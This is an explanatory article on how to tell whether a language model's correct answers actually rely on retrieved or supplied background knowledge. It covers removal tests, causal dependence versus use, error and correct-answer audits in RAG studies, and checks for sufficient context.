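# How to tell whether a language model's correct answers rely on the background knowledge it was given

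## Why a correct answer does not show that the supplied knowledge was used

In knowledge-augmented question answering, a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text of its own) receives background material together with a question. The question may come with a list of answer options or require a free answer. The background material may be passages from a web search, entries from a database of facts, or statements from another model. In the most common arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) describes newer systems that choose during a task when to search and what to fetch.

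*Supplied knowledge* is background text given to the model, whatever its source. *Parametric knowledge*, or memory for short, is what the model can produce without that text, from the numerical weights set in training. A model answers *closed-book* when it sees only the question and any options, and *open-book* when it also sees the supplied knowledge.

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *How Additional Knowledge can Improve Natural Language Commonsense Question Answering?*, gave BERT, a Google language model, sentences retrieved from knowledge bases. In one example, Kendall has taken her dog to the dog park, and the model must choose whether she will next walk the dog or meet other dog owners (the intended answer). The top sentence their system retrieved is about another person, Jody, who takes a dog to the dog park and as a result wants "to socialize with other dog owners".

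The question comes from *Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), a test built from ATOMIC, a database of everyday events with their usual causes and effects. Each question in the test has three options, although Mitra and colleagues print only two for this one. Mitra and colleagues made their own store of sentences by putting names into entries from the same database, so the sentence about Jody is closely related to the material behind the question, which is rarely true of supplied knowledge.

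Even so, BERT got it wrong. Mitra and colleagues list a slightly longer version of the question among the failures, although the system had retrieved the sentence. So a model can have the fact and still answer incorrectly. Inferring from a correct answer that the model used the fact is just as unreliable, and that mistake is much easier to make. If another model were given the same question and sentence and answered correctly, we would naturally credit the sentence, as Mitra and colleagues credited the retrieved text for most of the correct answers in a sample that they sorted by the knowledge present.

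### Routes to a correct answer

A model can arrive at "meet other dog owners" in at least five ways.

- It reads the supplied fact. It treats Kendall as a case like Jody's, takes "meet" as near enough to "socialize with", and chooses accordingly.
- It recalls the fact. Plenty of writing about dog parks mentions owners chatting while the dogs run about, and a model that trained on such writing needs no help from Jody.
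- It combines the two. The sentence contributes the wish to socialise, and memory contributes that people have to meet strangers before they can socialise with them.
- It exploits the wording of the options. It may have picked up in training, say, that right answers tend to be more specific than wrong ones.
- It guesses, and with three options a blind guess is right one time in three.

A model may answer correctly from memory of one specific fact, not only from general knowledge. In *Identity or Evidence?*, Brilli and Georgila (2026) examine tests in biology and medicine that give a model a file of evidence about a named gene or drug and ask how a trial turned out. A model that recognises the name may already know the recorded outcome. They argue that the score measures reasoning over the evidence only if the answer can be determined from the evidence but not from the name.

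Combining the supplied text with the model's memory matters most for questions that need several facts. If someone asks for the capital of the country where a certain chemist was born, the model may get the country from the passage and the capital from memory. *RARE* (2026), a framework for evaluating retrieval, has a separate category for questions that neither memory nor the retrieved text fully covers.

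A model can sometimes pick the right answer from the wording of the options alone. In an example from *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, the model sees only the options, which include styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. It might choose the soda can because soda is the only drink listed, or because it notices that the other things do not degrade and infers that the question is about recycling. *BenchMarker* treats the odd-one-out choice as the real flaw, since a model that has worked out the question is more or less answering it. Showing a model only the options is a standard way to check for this, and *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) applies it to legal exams. Sap and colleagues tried to prevent the problem in their own test by taking some of the wrong options from right answers to a different question about the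 same scene, so that they have the style of a right answer.

These routes are not sharply distinct. The words "other dog owners" appear in both the retrieved sentence and the correct option, so a model that only matched strings would pick the right option without understanding what Jody wanted or why. Such a model would use the supplied text, but whether it would be reading the text depends on how strictly we define reading.

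Accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right, counts all correct answers the same, however the model reached them. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary systems that both score 0.60 open-book. If one scores 0.10 closed-book and the other 0.50, the supplied knowledge has added 0.50 to the first system's score and only 0.10 to the second's. Reporting both scores shows how much the supplied knowledge raised overall accuracy, but not which individual answers relied on it. In the following invented example, two models answer the same 100 questions, once closed-book and once open-book.

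| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong closed-book, right open-book | 15 | 35 |
| Right closed-book, wrong open-book | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong both times | 25 | 5 |
| Total right closed-book | 60 | 60 |
| Total right open-book | 75 | 75 |

Both models rise from 60 to 75 correct answers. Model A gains 15 and loses none, while model B gains 35 and loses 20. The same totals could result from any number of gained answers from 15 to 40. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) warns of the same problem in comparisons of real models, where changes in opposite directions partly cancel, so an overall rate that barely moves can hide many changed answers.

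Suppose someone has the table's results for each question and finds the dog-park question in the top row for model A. The question would be in that row whether the model recalled the answer both times, recalled it closed-book and read it from the sentence open-book, or guessed correctly closed-book and read it open-book.

The row of gained answers is better evidence, but it also includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows 40 of the 100 answers and guesses blindly among three options on the other 60. It will get about 20 of those right and score about 60, so about a third of its correct answers will be lucky guesses. If it answers all the questions again with fresh guesses, about 13 answers will go from wrong to right and about 13 from right to wrong, even though it was given no background knowledge either time.

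### Presence, support, dependence and use

When people remark that an answer "used" the supplied knowledge, they may have any of four things in mind.

*Presence* means that the supplied knowledge includes the fact needed for the answer. *Sufficient context* is a stricter standard, which requires the supplied knowledge to contain enough information for a definite answer. The Jody sentence arguably meets only the first standard, because Kendall might be shy or in a hurry.

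The *favoured option* is the answer option that the supplied knowledge, read on its own, supports most. Here the knowledge clearly favours meeting other dog owners, whether or not the context is sufficient.

*Dependence* means that the answer would have been different without the supplied knowledge.

*Use* means that the supplied knowledge took part in producing the answer, whether or not the answer would have changed without it.

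A person can judge presence and support by reading the question and the supplied text, without running the model. Dependence concerns how the model behaves across two inputs, and the usual way to check it is a removal test, which repeats the question without the text. Use concerns what happened inside the model during the run that produced the answer. It is the hardest of the four to determine, and often the one that people care about.

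The supplied text can contain the needed fact without supporting the correct answer overall. Mitra and colleagues' system kept the ten best sentences for each option, so a model may well see sentences that support different answers. If one sentence is about Jody and nine are about people who go to the park to walk their dogs, the needed fact is present, but the text as a whole favours walking.

A model can also answer correctly when the supplied passages lack the information needed to work out the answer. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) describes questions about which of a few companies comes out ahead. The retrieved passages may lack the figures needed for the comparison but still mention the winner, and the model then repeats that name without comparing anything.

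An answer can also depend on text that does not support it. A clumsy argument for walking the dog might prompt a model to object and give the right answer, when it would have answered wrongly without the argument. By the definition above, that answer depends on the supplied text. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) count a piece of text as influential only when the model gives the answer that the text points to. This narrower definition suits their purpose of testing whether models can correctly report what their answers relied on. But it excludes cases like the one above, so anyone comparing two studies of "influence" has to check which definition each one uses.

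Dependence and use are the hardest pair to distinguish, and philosophers worked on this problem long before language models existed. Under David Lewis's 1973 definition, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), if two events both happened, one causally depends on the other if and only if it would not have happened without the other. Lewis later added a version for chancy processes, which fits models that choose their words partly at random. Under that version, an answer depends on the supplied text if the answer's chance would have been much lower without the text.

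Lewis saw that dependence is enough for causation but not required for it. For example, a woman sets two alarm clocks for seven, both ring, and she wakes. If either clock had failed, the other would have woken her at the same moment. Her waking therefore depends on neither clock by itself, but it would be odd to conclude that neither woke her.

An *overdetermined answer* is one that the model would have given from either the supplied knowledge or its parametric knowledge alone. If a model can answer the dog-park question from memory, removing the Jody sentence does not change the answer, so the answer does not depend on the sentence. The model may still have used the sentence, either alone or together with memory, or it may have ignored it. A removal test gives the same result in all three cases. Zhou and colleagues state this limit of their own measure: "Influence measures dependence, not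 internal reliance".

The philosopher Ned Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that the word "cause" covers two different relations. One is dependence. The other, which he calls production, is one event helping to bring about another, and it is close to use in the sense above. If Hall is right, no definition of dependence will capture use, because each relation can occur without the other. The alarm clocks show production without dependence. A system that searches the web only when its input contains no background text could show the reverse. Given the Jody sentence, it skips the search, ignores what the sentence says and answers correctly from memory. Without the sentence, it would have searched, landed on a misleading page and answered wrongly. The correct answer therefore depends on the sentence, even though the system used none of its information about Jody. Hall calls this pattern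 double prevention, because the sentence prevented a search that would have prevented the correct answer.

### Why the route matters in practice

How a model reached a correct answer matters because people take that answer as evidence about its other answers. Someone who needed only that one answer would have no reason to care how the model reached it.

A model that answers correctly from memory may be wrong once the facts change. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) lists timeliness among the weaknesses of parametric knowledge that updatable external text is meant to fix. Suppose a town's website assistant names the mayor correctly with the council's page in its input. When a new mayor is elected and the page is updated, a model that was using the page gives the new name, but one that was answering from memory may still give the old name despite the updated page in its input. Counting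 correct answers before the election would not have distinguished the two models.

A model's memory of its training data can also hide a broken retriever. If the retriever returns the wrong documents about a subject the model knows well, the answers stay correct and nobody investigates. The fault becomes apparent when users ask about something that was never in the training data, such as the firm's own contracts. *Quantifying Memorization and Parametric Response Rates in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines a measure for this, the unsupported correctness rate, which is the probability that an answer is right given that the retriever failed to return the right sources. When this rate is high, overall accuracy is a poor way to detect retrieval failures, even though the system may look robust.

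Readers often see an answer with a source attached, but the answer may not have come from that source. In an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that states this. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already known the answer and then looked for a document that agreed. The output is the same in either case. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) argues that a citation implies both that the passage supports the statement and that the statement came from the passage. A reader can check the support by opening the document, but cannot see where the statement came from. If the model chose the document because it agreed with the answer, their agreement does not show whether the model weighed the evidence.

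Sometimes an answer is more useful if it did not depend on the supplied text. Zhou and colleagues consider a user who suggests an answer and asks the model what it thinks. The model's agreement is a second opinion only if the model would have given the same answer without the suggestion.

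## Sorting correct and wrong answers by the state of the knowledge

An auditor samples a model's answers, reads the question and the supplied knowledge for each one, and records the state of that knowledge, such as whether it contains the needed fact or supports a different answer. Many audits cover only wrong answers because they are meant to find what to repair. Mitra and colleagues, who reported the dog-park failure, also labelled correct answers. Their models are long out of date, but the design is still a good place to start.

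### An audit of both correct and wrong answers

They tested BERT and RoBERTa, a later version of BERT that Facebook trained on more text. The questions came from three tests of common sense. Social IQA is the test that includes the dog park question. Physical Interaction QA (PIQA) gives a practical goal and two ways of reaching it. Abductive NLI gives two observations, and the model must choose which of two hypotheses better explains how the first led to the second. In one example, Ron starts a job as a landscaper and is immediately fired for insubordination. The two hypotheses are that Ron called his boss an idiot and that his boss called him one.

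Each test had its own store of background text: titles and headings of how-to articles for PIQA, sentences made from ATOMIC for Social IQA, and about 100,000 five-sentence stories about daily life for abductive NLI. For each answer option, the system searched the store using the content words of the question and that option, re-ranked the results and kept the top ten.

Some of these stores were closer to the tests than others. *Commonsense Reasoning with Implicit Knowledge in Natural Language* (Banerjee, Mishra and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the same work, classifies the stories as "directly derived" knowledge for abductive NLI, the ATOMIC sentences as partially derived, and the how-to headings as only relevant. For 41.9% of the abductive questions, the story store supplied text that included at least one of the question's two observations. An auditor should therefore expect to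 find exact knowledge more often for abductive NLI than for PIQA, even if the search works equally well for both.

For each test, Mitra and colleagues randomly drew 100 questions that their best model had answered correctly and 100 that it had answered wrongly. They sorted the correct answers into four categories. They give no examples labelled by category, but questions elsewhere in the paper show what each category could cover.

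- *Exact knowledge is present.* A question asks how to make orange paint, and the retrieved text says to mix yellow and red.
- *Related knowledge is present.* Remy has saved a town from destruction after a tornado, and the question is how others would feel. The retrieved sentence is about Peyton, who saves a city, with the result that others feel gratitude.
- *Knowledge is present only for the correct option.* To avoid straining your neck during sit-ups, should you place your tongue or your elbow in the roof of your mouth? The retrieved text comes from instructions for "Superbrain Yoga", which include putting the tongue there. It has nothing to do with sit-ups or necks, but it does echo the right option.
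- *No knowledge is present.* One PIQA question asks how to "call the fuzz", and the options are to dial 911 or to look under "fuzz" in your contacts. If the how-to headings contain nothing about slang for the police, a model has to get this one from memory or by guessing.

They used four different categories for the errors.

- *The knowledge is insufficient.* Someone has burnt their tongue and must choose between salt and sugar, but the retrieved advice is to chew menthol gum. In 8 of the 100 PIQA errors, the text matched the goal but offered some other solution.
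- *The knowledge is present for the wrong answer.* Mary's mother brings home too many bananas, and the family finds "the best way ever to eat a banana". The right hypothesis is that they made chocolate-covered frozen bananas, and the wrong one is that Mary made pineapple splits. The retrieved story mentions banana splits, so it shares a conspicuous word with the wrong hypothesis. Mitra and colleagues found 34 abductive errors in which the wrong hypothesis had more words in common with the observations and the knowledge.
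- *The knowledge is appropriate but the model fails.* This is the dog-park question.
- *The gold label is questionable.* The gold label is the answer that the makers of the test marked as correct. Lisa goes for a bike ride that turns into a great adventure, either because she followed a cat off the trail or because she saw a lot of great food. Mitra and colleagues describe this question as open-ended, since many hypotheses could explain the two observations.

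The four error categories come from the paper's supplement. The main text uses three, so anyone who quotes a share of errors from this work needs to say which set of categories it is based on.

The audit found that BERT answered quite a few questions correctly with no relevant knowledge and got others wrong with good knowledge in its input. For 29 of the 100 correct *Social IQA* answers, the input contained only partial information relevant to the question.

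### From "present" to "because of"

Mitra and colleagues sorted the correct answers and wrote that about two thirds of them were "because of" relevant knowledge. The labels do not support that wording. An auditor chooses "exact" or "related" after reading the question and some retrieved sentences and finding that they match, but does not observe whether the model used those sentences.

If "because of" means dependence, the paper's own scores suggest a share well below two thirds. On abductive NLI, the best BERT model answered 75.1% of the questions correctly with retrieved stories. Another BERT model, which had trained on the same stories but answered without any retrieved text, got 27.3% wrong. So at most about 36% of the first model's correct answers (27.3/75.1) can have depended on the retrieved text. The comparison is imperfect because the two models were trained separately, and removing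 the text from a model that had learned to expect it might have lowered the score more.

"Because of" could also mean that the model used the knowledge it was given, and in that sense the two-thirds figure might be right. This is hard to check because, before the best abductive model learned to answer questions, it was trained on the same stories that the retriever later gave it. The model could therefore have got the same information from its input or from its weights, and for many of its correct answers, either source alone may have been enough.

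Banerjee and colleagues are more careful on this point in the slides for the 2021 version. They report that over 50% of the correct predictions on each test "have implicit knowledge". The labels can support this claim, since it is only about whether the knowledge was present. But on the same slide they attribute most of the PIQA errors to "distracting knowledge". The model might have made those mistakes without the distracting text, just as it might have answered other questions correctly without the helpful text.

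### A procedure that gives each answer one label

The 2019 categories are hard to compare across the two samples because correct answers and errors have different lists of categories. For example, the sentences about Peyton and Jody each describe another person in nearly the same situation as the person in the question. The Jody sentence was labeled "appropriate" after the model failed, but an auditor could easily label the Peyton sentence "related" if the model answered correctly. The state of the knowledge is the same in both cases, so the labels would differ only because of the model's success.

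The list for correct answers also has no category for knowledge that supports a wrong option, although Mitra and colleagues found correct abductive answers in such cases. It has no category for questionable gold labels either, but if some labels in a test are wrong, some of the answers counted as correct are wrong too.

Using a single list for both samples avoids these problems. The auditor goes through these steps for each question and stops at the first label that fits.

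1. Check the gold label. If a careful reader would reject it, or would accept another option just as readily, the label is *doubtful key*.
2. Look for anything in the supplied knowledge that bears on the choice between the options. If there is nothing, the label is *no relevant knowledge*.
3. Decide which option the knowledge favours when read as a whole. If it favours an option other than the correct one, the label is *favours a wrong option*.
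4. If it supports the correct option and a wrong one about equally, the label is *undecided*.
5. Otherwise the knowledge favours the correct option. If it contains enough information for a definite answer, the label is *sufficient*, and if not, *partial*.

The auditor can complete all of these steps without knowing which option the model chose, and it is better not to know. A separate column records whether the model was right, so "the knowledge is appropriate but the model fails" becomes a sufficient context combined with a wrong answer. The table shows roughly where the 2019 categories would go.

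| State of the knowledge | 2019 category if the answer is correct | 2019 category if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful key | None | Questionable gold label |
| No relevant knowledge | No knowledge | Insufficient |
| Favours a wrong option | None | Present for the wrong answer |
| Undecided | Exact or related | Present for the wrong answer, or appropriate |
| Partial | Related, or only for the correct option | Insufficient, or appropriate |
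| Sufficient | Exact | Appropriate but the model fails |

The old categories overlap in the cells with two entries. If the retrieved text supports both options, the knowledge is "present for the wrong answer" and may also be "appropriate", and the 2019 scheme doesn't determine which label the auditor should choose. An ordered procedure settles this by convention, but auditors still need judgement. A generous reader would label the Jody sentence *sufficient*, while a strict reader would label it *partial*. The banana story favours the wrong option if the auditor goes by the word "splits". If the auditor goes by the meaning, it leans towards the right option, if anything, because a pineapple split is a poor explanation of the best way ever to eat a banana. The instructions must specify which kind of reading auditors should use.

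Percentages are hard to interpret when an audit allows several labels per answer. *Expert-Guided Prompting and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Medical Service Question Answering* (2025) reports a manual check of 50 of 661 errors on multiple-choice questions for ambulance staff. The results are 42.4% reasoning errors, 20.3% retrieval errors, 20.3% failures to use the relevant knowledge, 15.3% misread questions and 1.7% abstentions. No whole number of errors out of 50 gives 42.4%, but the percentages match 59 labels split 25, 12, 12, 9 and 1, so some errors probably received more than one label. If so, 25 of the 50 errors, or 50%, involved faulty reasoning.

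Single labels also hide errors that later steps would have caught. *KohakuRAG* (2026) applies an ordered procedure to 2,583 predictions from a system that answers questions and cites references. It first checks whether the system's answer or the answer key is blank, then compares the values, and checks the references only if the value is correct. An answer with a wrong value and a wrong reference therefore counts only as a wrong value, so the number of "reference mismatches" understates the number of bad references.

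*LongMemEval-V2* (2026), a test of how well AI agents remember earlier tasks, also gives each wrong answer exactly one label. An error counts as a retrieval miss if the system failed to return the right record of an earlier task, and as a reading error if the returned text included that record, the right web address or the text of the correct answer. Because this rule checks only whether one of these items is present, it could label a retrieval failure as a reading error when the correct answer is a common word or a small number that appears in text that does not help to answer the question.

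### Audits of errors alone

In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Enhanced Commonsense Question Answering via Knowledge-to-Text Transformation*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2021) used ConceptNet, a database that links everyday concepts by relations such as "is used for" or "is located in". Their system looked for chains of links between the concepts in a question and those in each option, and turned the chains into plain sentences with fixed templates. XLNet, a language model, then read the sentences and chose among five options. The researchers drew 50 of XLNet's errors at random and sorted 49 of them into three main groups.

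The largest group, with 21 errors, is "indistinguishable knowledge". One question asks what airplanes do as they arrive at the gate. The system had found that airplanes can slow down, the correct answer, and that they can speed up, the answer the model chose. Both facts are true, and neither is about arriving at a gate. This is an *undecided* case in the procedure above.

Another 15 errors are cases of "noisy knowledge". In one example, a person takes a seat, the curtains draw back, and the person enjoys the show. The retrieved text includes the useful fact that curtains are found in shows, but surrounds it with statements such as "cover is opposite to back", and the model chose "movie" instead of "show". In the remaining 13 errors, the retrieved text contained no useful knowledge. For a question about what lightweight, hollow things help some animals to fly, the system retrieved the facts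 that bones are located in a person and that a person desires to fly.

The knowledge behind a single error can be both "noisy" and "indistinguishable", because the first term refers to how much irrelevant text there is and the second to how evenly the knowledge supports the options. In the curtain example, the retrieved text also links both curtains and movies to theatres, which gives the wrong option some support. An auditor who cared most about the balance of support could have classed this error as "indistinguishable" instead.

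Bian and colleagues conclude that noisy and indistinguishable knowledge caused more than 70% of the errors. Those two groups make up 36 of the 50 errors, but one of the paper's own experiments suggests that better knowledge would have prevented a smaller share. When the retrieved facts were replaced with explanations that people had written for each question, XLNet's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 85.1%, a net reduction in errors of about a third. The experiment does not show exactly how many of the old errors were due to the knowledge, because some of the human explanations may have been unhelpful and any new errors are subtracted from the net figure. But it is much better evidence on that question than the labels are.

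*FaithfulRAG* (2025) sorts errors by what the model does instead of by what the text contains. The model answers each question once without the supplied text and once with it. If it gives the same wrong answer both times, the method counts the error as "over-confidence", meaning that the model ignored the text in favour of its memory. If the answer changes to something that appears in the text but is incorrect, the method counts the model as misled. On *MuSiQue*, a test whose questions require several facts, Llama 3.1 8B made over-confidence errors on 13.6% of the questions and was misled on 5.2%. A prompt meant to make the model follow the text reduced over-confidence errors to 8.1%, but misled answers rose to 7.8%. Overall errors fell only from 32.1% to 29.6%.

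These labels add information that no reader could get from the text, but someone still has to read the text to interpret them. If the text favours the same wrong answer that the model gives from memory, the answer will stay the same even if the model follows the text exactly. The method would attribute this to over-confidence. An auditor who had read the text would label the text *favours a wrong option* and would be much less sure that the model had ignored it.

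### Assigning an error to a stage of the system

A developer usually wants to know which part of a system to repair. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) sort errors by the stage that produced them. Their system cuts documents into short passages (chunking), fetches the passages most similar to the question (retrieval), reorders them and discards the weakest (reranking), and has a language model write the answer (generation). They describe 16 types of error: three in chunking, three in retrieval, two in reranking and eight in generation.

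An auditor who looks only at the supplied text can miss chunking errors. In one example, the question was which platform a company called Sunrise Holidays introduced in April 2019. The system found the right document, but it had split the text just after the sentence that named an online booking platform. The model received the next passage, which refers only to "this user-friendly platform", and answered that the platform was not specified. An auditor with only that passage would record that the needed fact was missing, and would probably blame the search.

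"Parametric overreliance", where the model relies on what it already knows instead of the documents, is the type most directly related to memory. In the example, the documents do not give a company's total liabilities, and the model should say so. Instead, it calculates a figure by adding and subtracting sums for an acquisition, some financing and a restructuring. Leung and colleagues attribute this calculation to financial knowledge from training.

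For each error, their automatic tool first identifies the passages the answer requires. On one of their two test collections, a language model selects these passages ten times, and the tool keeps those the model chose more than eight times. The tool then works backwards from the final stage.

1. If more than half of the needed passages reached the model that writes the answer, the error belongs to generation. The same applies if there are no needed passages, since the question is then probably unanswerable.
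2. Otherwise, if the retriever had found a needed passage and the reranker dropped it, the error belongs to reranking.
3. Otherwise, a language model lists the concepts in the question and checks which of them occur in the needed passages. If fewer than 80% do, the error belongs to chunking, because the cuts have probably separated the facts from the words that would have identified them.
4. Any error that remains belongs to retrieval.

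Leung and colleagues also tried a version that works forwards from chunking, but it classified no chunking errors correctly. When they labelled errors by hand, however, they chose the earliest stage at which something had gone wrong, reasoning that early faults lead to later ones. The tool's labels matched the hand labels for 57.8% of the errors. People more often labelled errors as retrieval failures, while the tool more often labelled them as generation failures.

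Some of this disagreement follows from the rule itself. One of their questions asks which of two defendants, H. Price or G. Torres, received the longer sentence. The passage about Torres reached the model, but the reranker had dropped the one about Price. If the question needs only those two passages, exactly half arrived, so the tool would correctly assign the error to reranking. If the question had named three defendants and two of the three needed passages had arrived, the tool would assign the error to generation because more than half reached the model. Yet no model could have found the third defendant's sentence in the text it received.

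Unanswerable questions cause a similar difficulty. When the model was asked which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades on, it answered "The New York Stock Exchange" because irrelevant passages mentioned New York. Leung and colleagues use this as an example of a reranking error. But the documents do not contain the answer, so no passages should count as needed, and the first step of the rule would classify it as a generation error.

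The distribution of errors differed greatly between collections. DragonBall has questions about finance, law and medicine, in English and Chinese, and CLAPnq has natural questions about Wikipedia articles. The shares below are calculated from the counts for each error type. For chunking in the English part of DragonBall, the paper reports 29.7%, but its counts (239 of 832) give 28.7%.

| | DragonBall, English | DragonBall, Chinese | CLAPnq |
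|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 832 | 1,284 | 1,222 |
| Chunking | 28.7% | 15.1% | 0% |
| Retrieval | 31.5% | 25.0% | 21.7% |
| Reranking | 7.1% | 31.1% | 2.0% |
| Generation | 32.7% | 28.8% | 76.4% |

CLAPnq has no chunking errors because people had already divided its documents into self-contained passages. Half of its errors (607) are misinterpretations, in which the model misuses or misrepresents the passages it was given. Parametric overreliance accounts for 46 errors on CLAPnq, four on DragonBall's English questions and none on its Chinese ones. Leung and colleagues attribute the difference to subject matter, because a model may well have encountered CLAPnq's Wikipedia topics in training but is unlikely to know about the particular companies and court cases in DragonBall.

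They then used the labels to choose repairs for the English system, cutting the documents at sentence boundaries and passing more passages to the model. Total errors fell from 832 to 534. Chunking errors fell from 239 to 88 and retrieval errors from 262 to 130, but generation errors rose from 272 to 288. Because they made the changes together and the same tool labelled the errors before and after, the experiment cannot confirm the label of any single error. It does suggest that the labels, taken together, were good enough to guide repairs that worked.

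### What is lost without the correct answers

None of this reveals how common a given state of knowledge is among the answers that the model got right. Suppose an audit finds no relevant knowledge in 40 of 100 errors. That sounds like a case for a better search system. If only 5 of 100 correct answers also lacked relevant knowledge, it is a fairly strong case. If 40 of 100 correct answers lacked it too, then missing knowledge is no more common when the model fails than when it succeeds, and the audit gives no reason to think that the search was behind the errors. (With samples of 100, small differences could easily be due to chance.)

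The 13 errors without useful knowledge in the study by Bian and colleagues may have had other causes. XLNet scored 68.9% on the same test with no ConceptNet facts, so it could answer most of the questions from memory or from their wording. Many of the correct answers in the study may well have come with facts as useless as the one about bones being located in a person, but nobody sampled those answers.

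An audit of errors also misses the cases in which the search fails but the model answers correctly from memory. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) examines a system in which a small model grades the retrieved documents before Phi-3-mini, a small language model from Microsoft, writes the answer. When the grader rejected every document, the system still correctly answered 73% of the questions about countries and 55% of those about sports, but 0% of those about authors, composers and directors. The paper attributes the correct answers to Phi-3-mini's own memory. Part of the difference is that the model already knew more of the answers about countries. Someone who audited only the errors would find rejected documents behind the failures on authors and composers, and might attribute the whole difference to a better search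 for countries.

Parametric overreliance has the same limitation. Leung and colleagues classify it as a type of error, so the count includes answers that ignore the documents only when they are wrong. The 46 cases on CLAPnq therefore don't measure how often the system answered from memory. If its memory of Wikipedia is good, most answers from memory will be correct, and the taxonomy doesn't cover those.

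## Checking whether the needed fact is present

To label the supplied knowledge, an auditor has to decide whether it contains the needed fact. A person can read the text for a few dozen answers, but for thousands, auditors use a text search or another model. These tools give different results often enough to change which correct answers look unsupported.

### Searching for the answer or its source

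The simplest test is to search the supplied text for the exact words of the correct answer, but this can produce both false negatives and false positives. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about how many food allergens must appear on labels in the United States. The answer is nine, since sesame was added in 2023, and the supporting Wikipedia article has a table of them. If the article never states the total, a search for "nine" finds nothing, even though a reader could count the rows. The same search would match a page about nine children with nut allergies, which doesn't answer the question.

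The search can also miss a fact that the supplied text words slightly differently. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient Context*, saw the same problem when they graded answers by string matching, which rejected "August 13, 1896" because the answer key had "13 August 1896", and "Jerry Buss" because the key had "Gerald Hatten Buss".

Questions that need several facts cause a different error. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) uses the example "When was the director of the film *Parasite* born?" One passage names the director as Bong Joon-ho, a second gives his birth year, 1969, and a third mentions an award the film won. If a model receives only the second and third passages, a search for "1969" succeeds, but neither passage connects Bong to the film.

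String matching is still informative on average. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) scores answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct answer. The mean score was 0.596 when the correct answer appeared in the text the model received and 0.123 when it did not. Some of the paper's questions come from HotpotQA, a test that requires facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Even when the retriever had found every needed paragraph, trimming the text to fit a length limit removed the answer for 27% of these questions. An auditor should therefore search the text that reached the model rather than the documents the retriever found.

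Some evaluations check only that the retriever returned text similar to the question, not that the text contains the answer. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (Hu, Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 135 questions about Mexican financial regulation that had passed such a check. AI agents looked for each fact the answer required and quoted the supporting words, and a program confirmed that the quotations were in the text. The text contained all the needed facts for 98 questions, some of them for 13 and none for 22. The other two questions were defective.

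Another shortcut is to check whether the supplied text includes a document that the makers of the test marked as relevant. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) describes a question about why glucose meters respond to glucose but not to other sugars. The system retrieved a document explaining that the meters use an enzyme specific to glucose. The test makers marked that document as irrelevant, but marked another containing the same passage word for word as relevant. The shortcut would therefore wrongly label the retrieved text insufficient.

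This error becomes more common as retrieval improves. Kochergin and Konovalov ran four retrievers of increasing quality and had a language model judge whether each set of documents supported the answer. Leaving aside partial cases, the model judged 68% of the weakest retriever's sets without a marked document insufficient, compared with 10% for the strongest retriever. A stronger model that labelled a sample without being told which retriever had produced each set gave 70% and 21%. Better retrievers often find copies of the marked document, neighbouring passages from the same page, or other documents on the same point.

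This error can also distort the unsupported correctness rate, described earlier. If a retrieval counts as failed whenever the marked documents are missing, better retrieval can raise the rate just by putting the answer in more of the supposed failures. *IRB* (2026), a method for building tests of factual accuracy, says this may have affected its own results, and that unmarked documents may also help a model recall an answer they do not contain.

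### Checking whether the text entails the answer

A text *entails* a statement if anyone who accepts the text should also accept the statement. To test whether a fact is present, an auditor combines the question and its known answer into one statement, such as "the director of *Parasite* was born in 1969", and checks whether the supplied text entails it. With this test, the auditor can accept a paraphrase and disregard an unrelated "nine". Applied strictly, the test also rules out the two *Parasite* passages that never name the director.

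An entailment check depends on the answer key being right. One of the regulatory questions that Hu and colleagues audited asked for an amount in a tax rule. The supplied text had the current figure, but the key had an older one, so four models were marked wrong for giving the current figure. An entailment check against that key would have found that the text did not support the key's answer, even though the text did answer the question.

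An entailment model can also miss a fact when a long text is split into chunks. Joren and colleagues tested a model this way, scoring each chunk of the supplied text separately and keeping the highest score. If Bong's name is in one chunk and his birth year in another, neither chunk entails the full statement, though together they do.

### Sufficient context

Joren and colleagues call context *sufficient* for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the same study, say more plainly that the context must contain all the information needed for a definitive answer. Context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

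In their example, someone asks which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A text that places the room at CERN is sufficient. A text explaining that 404 errors come from mistyped addresses and deleted pages is highly relevant but insufficient.

The definition doesn't mention the correct answer, so it can be used in a live system, where nobody knows the answer yet. But this also means that a text can be both sufficient and false. For example, a page that wrongly places room 404 at another laboratory is still sufficient, because it supports a definite answer. An auditor who wants to know whether the text contains the fact behind the *correct* answer has to check that separately. The ordered procedure in the previous section does this by labelling text *sufficient* only if it favours the correct option.

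For questions with several steps, Joren and colleagues assume that a reader can combine up to four facts, but the text has to provide the connections between them. Their instructions to the rater include a question about the year the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The text names the publisher as the British Railways Board and elsewhere gives the board's dates as 1963 to 2001, so it is sufficient even though no single sentence answers the question.

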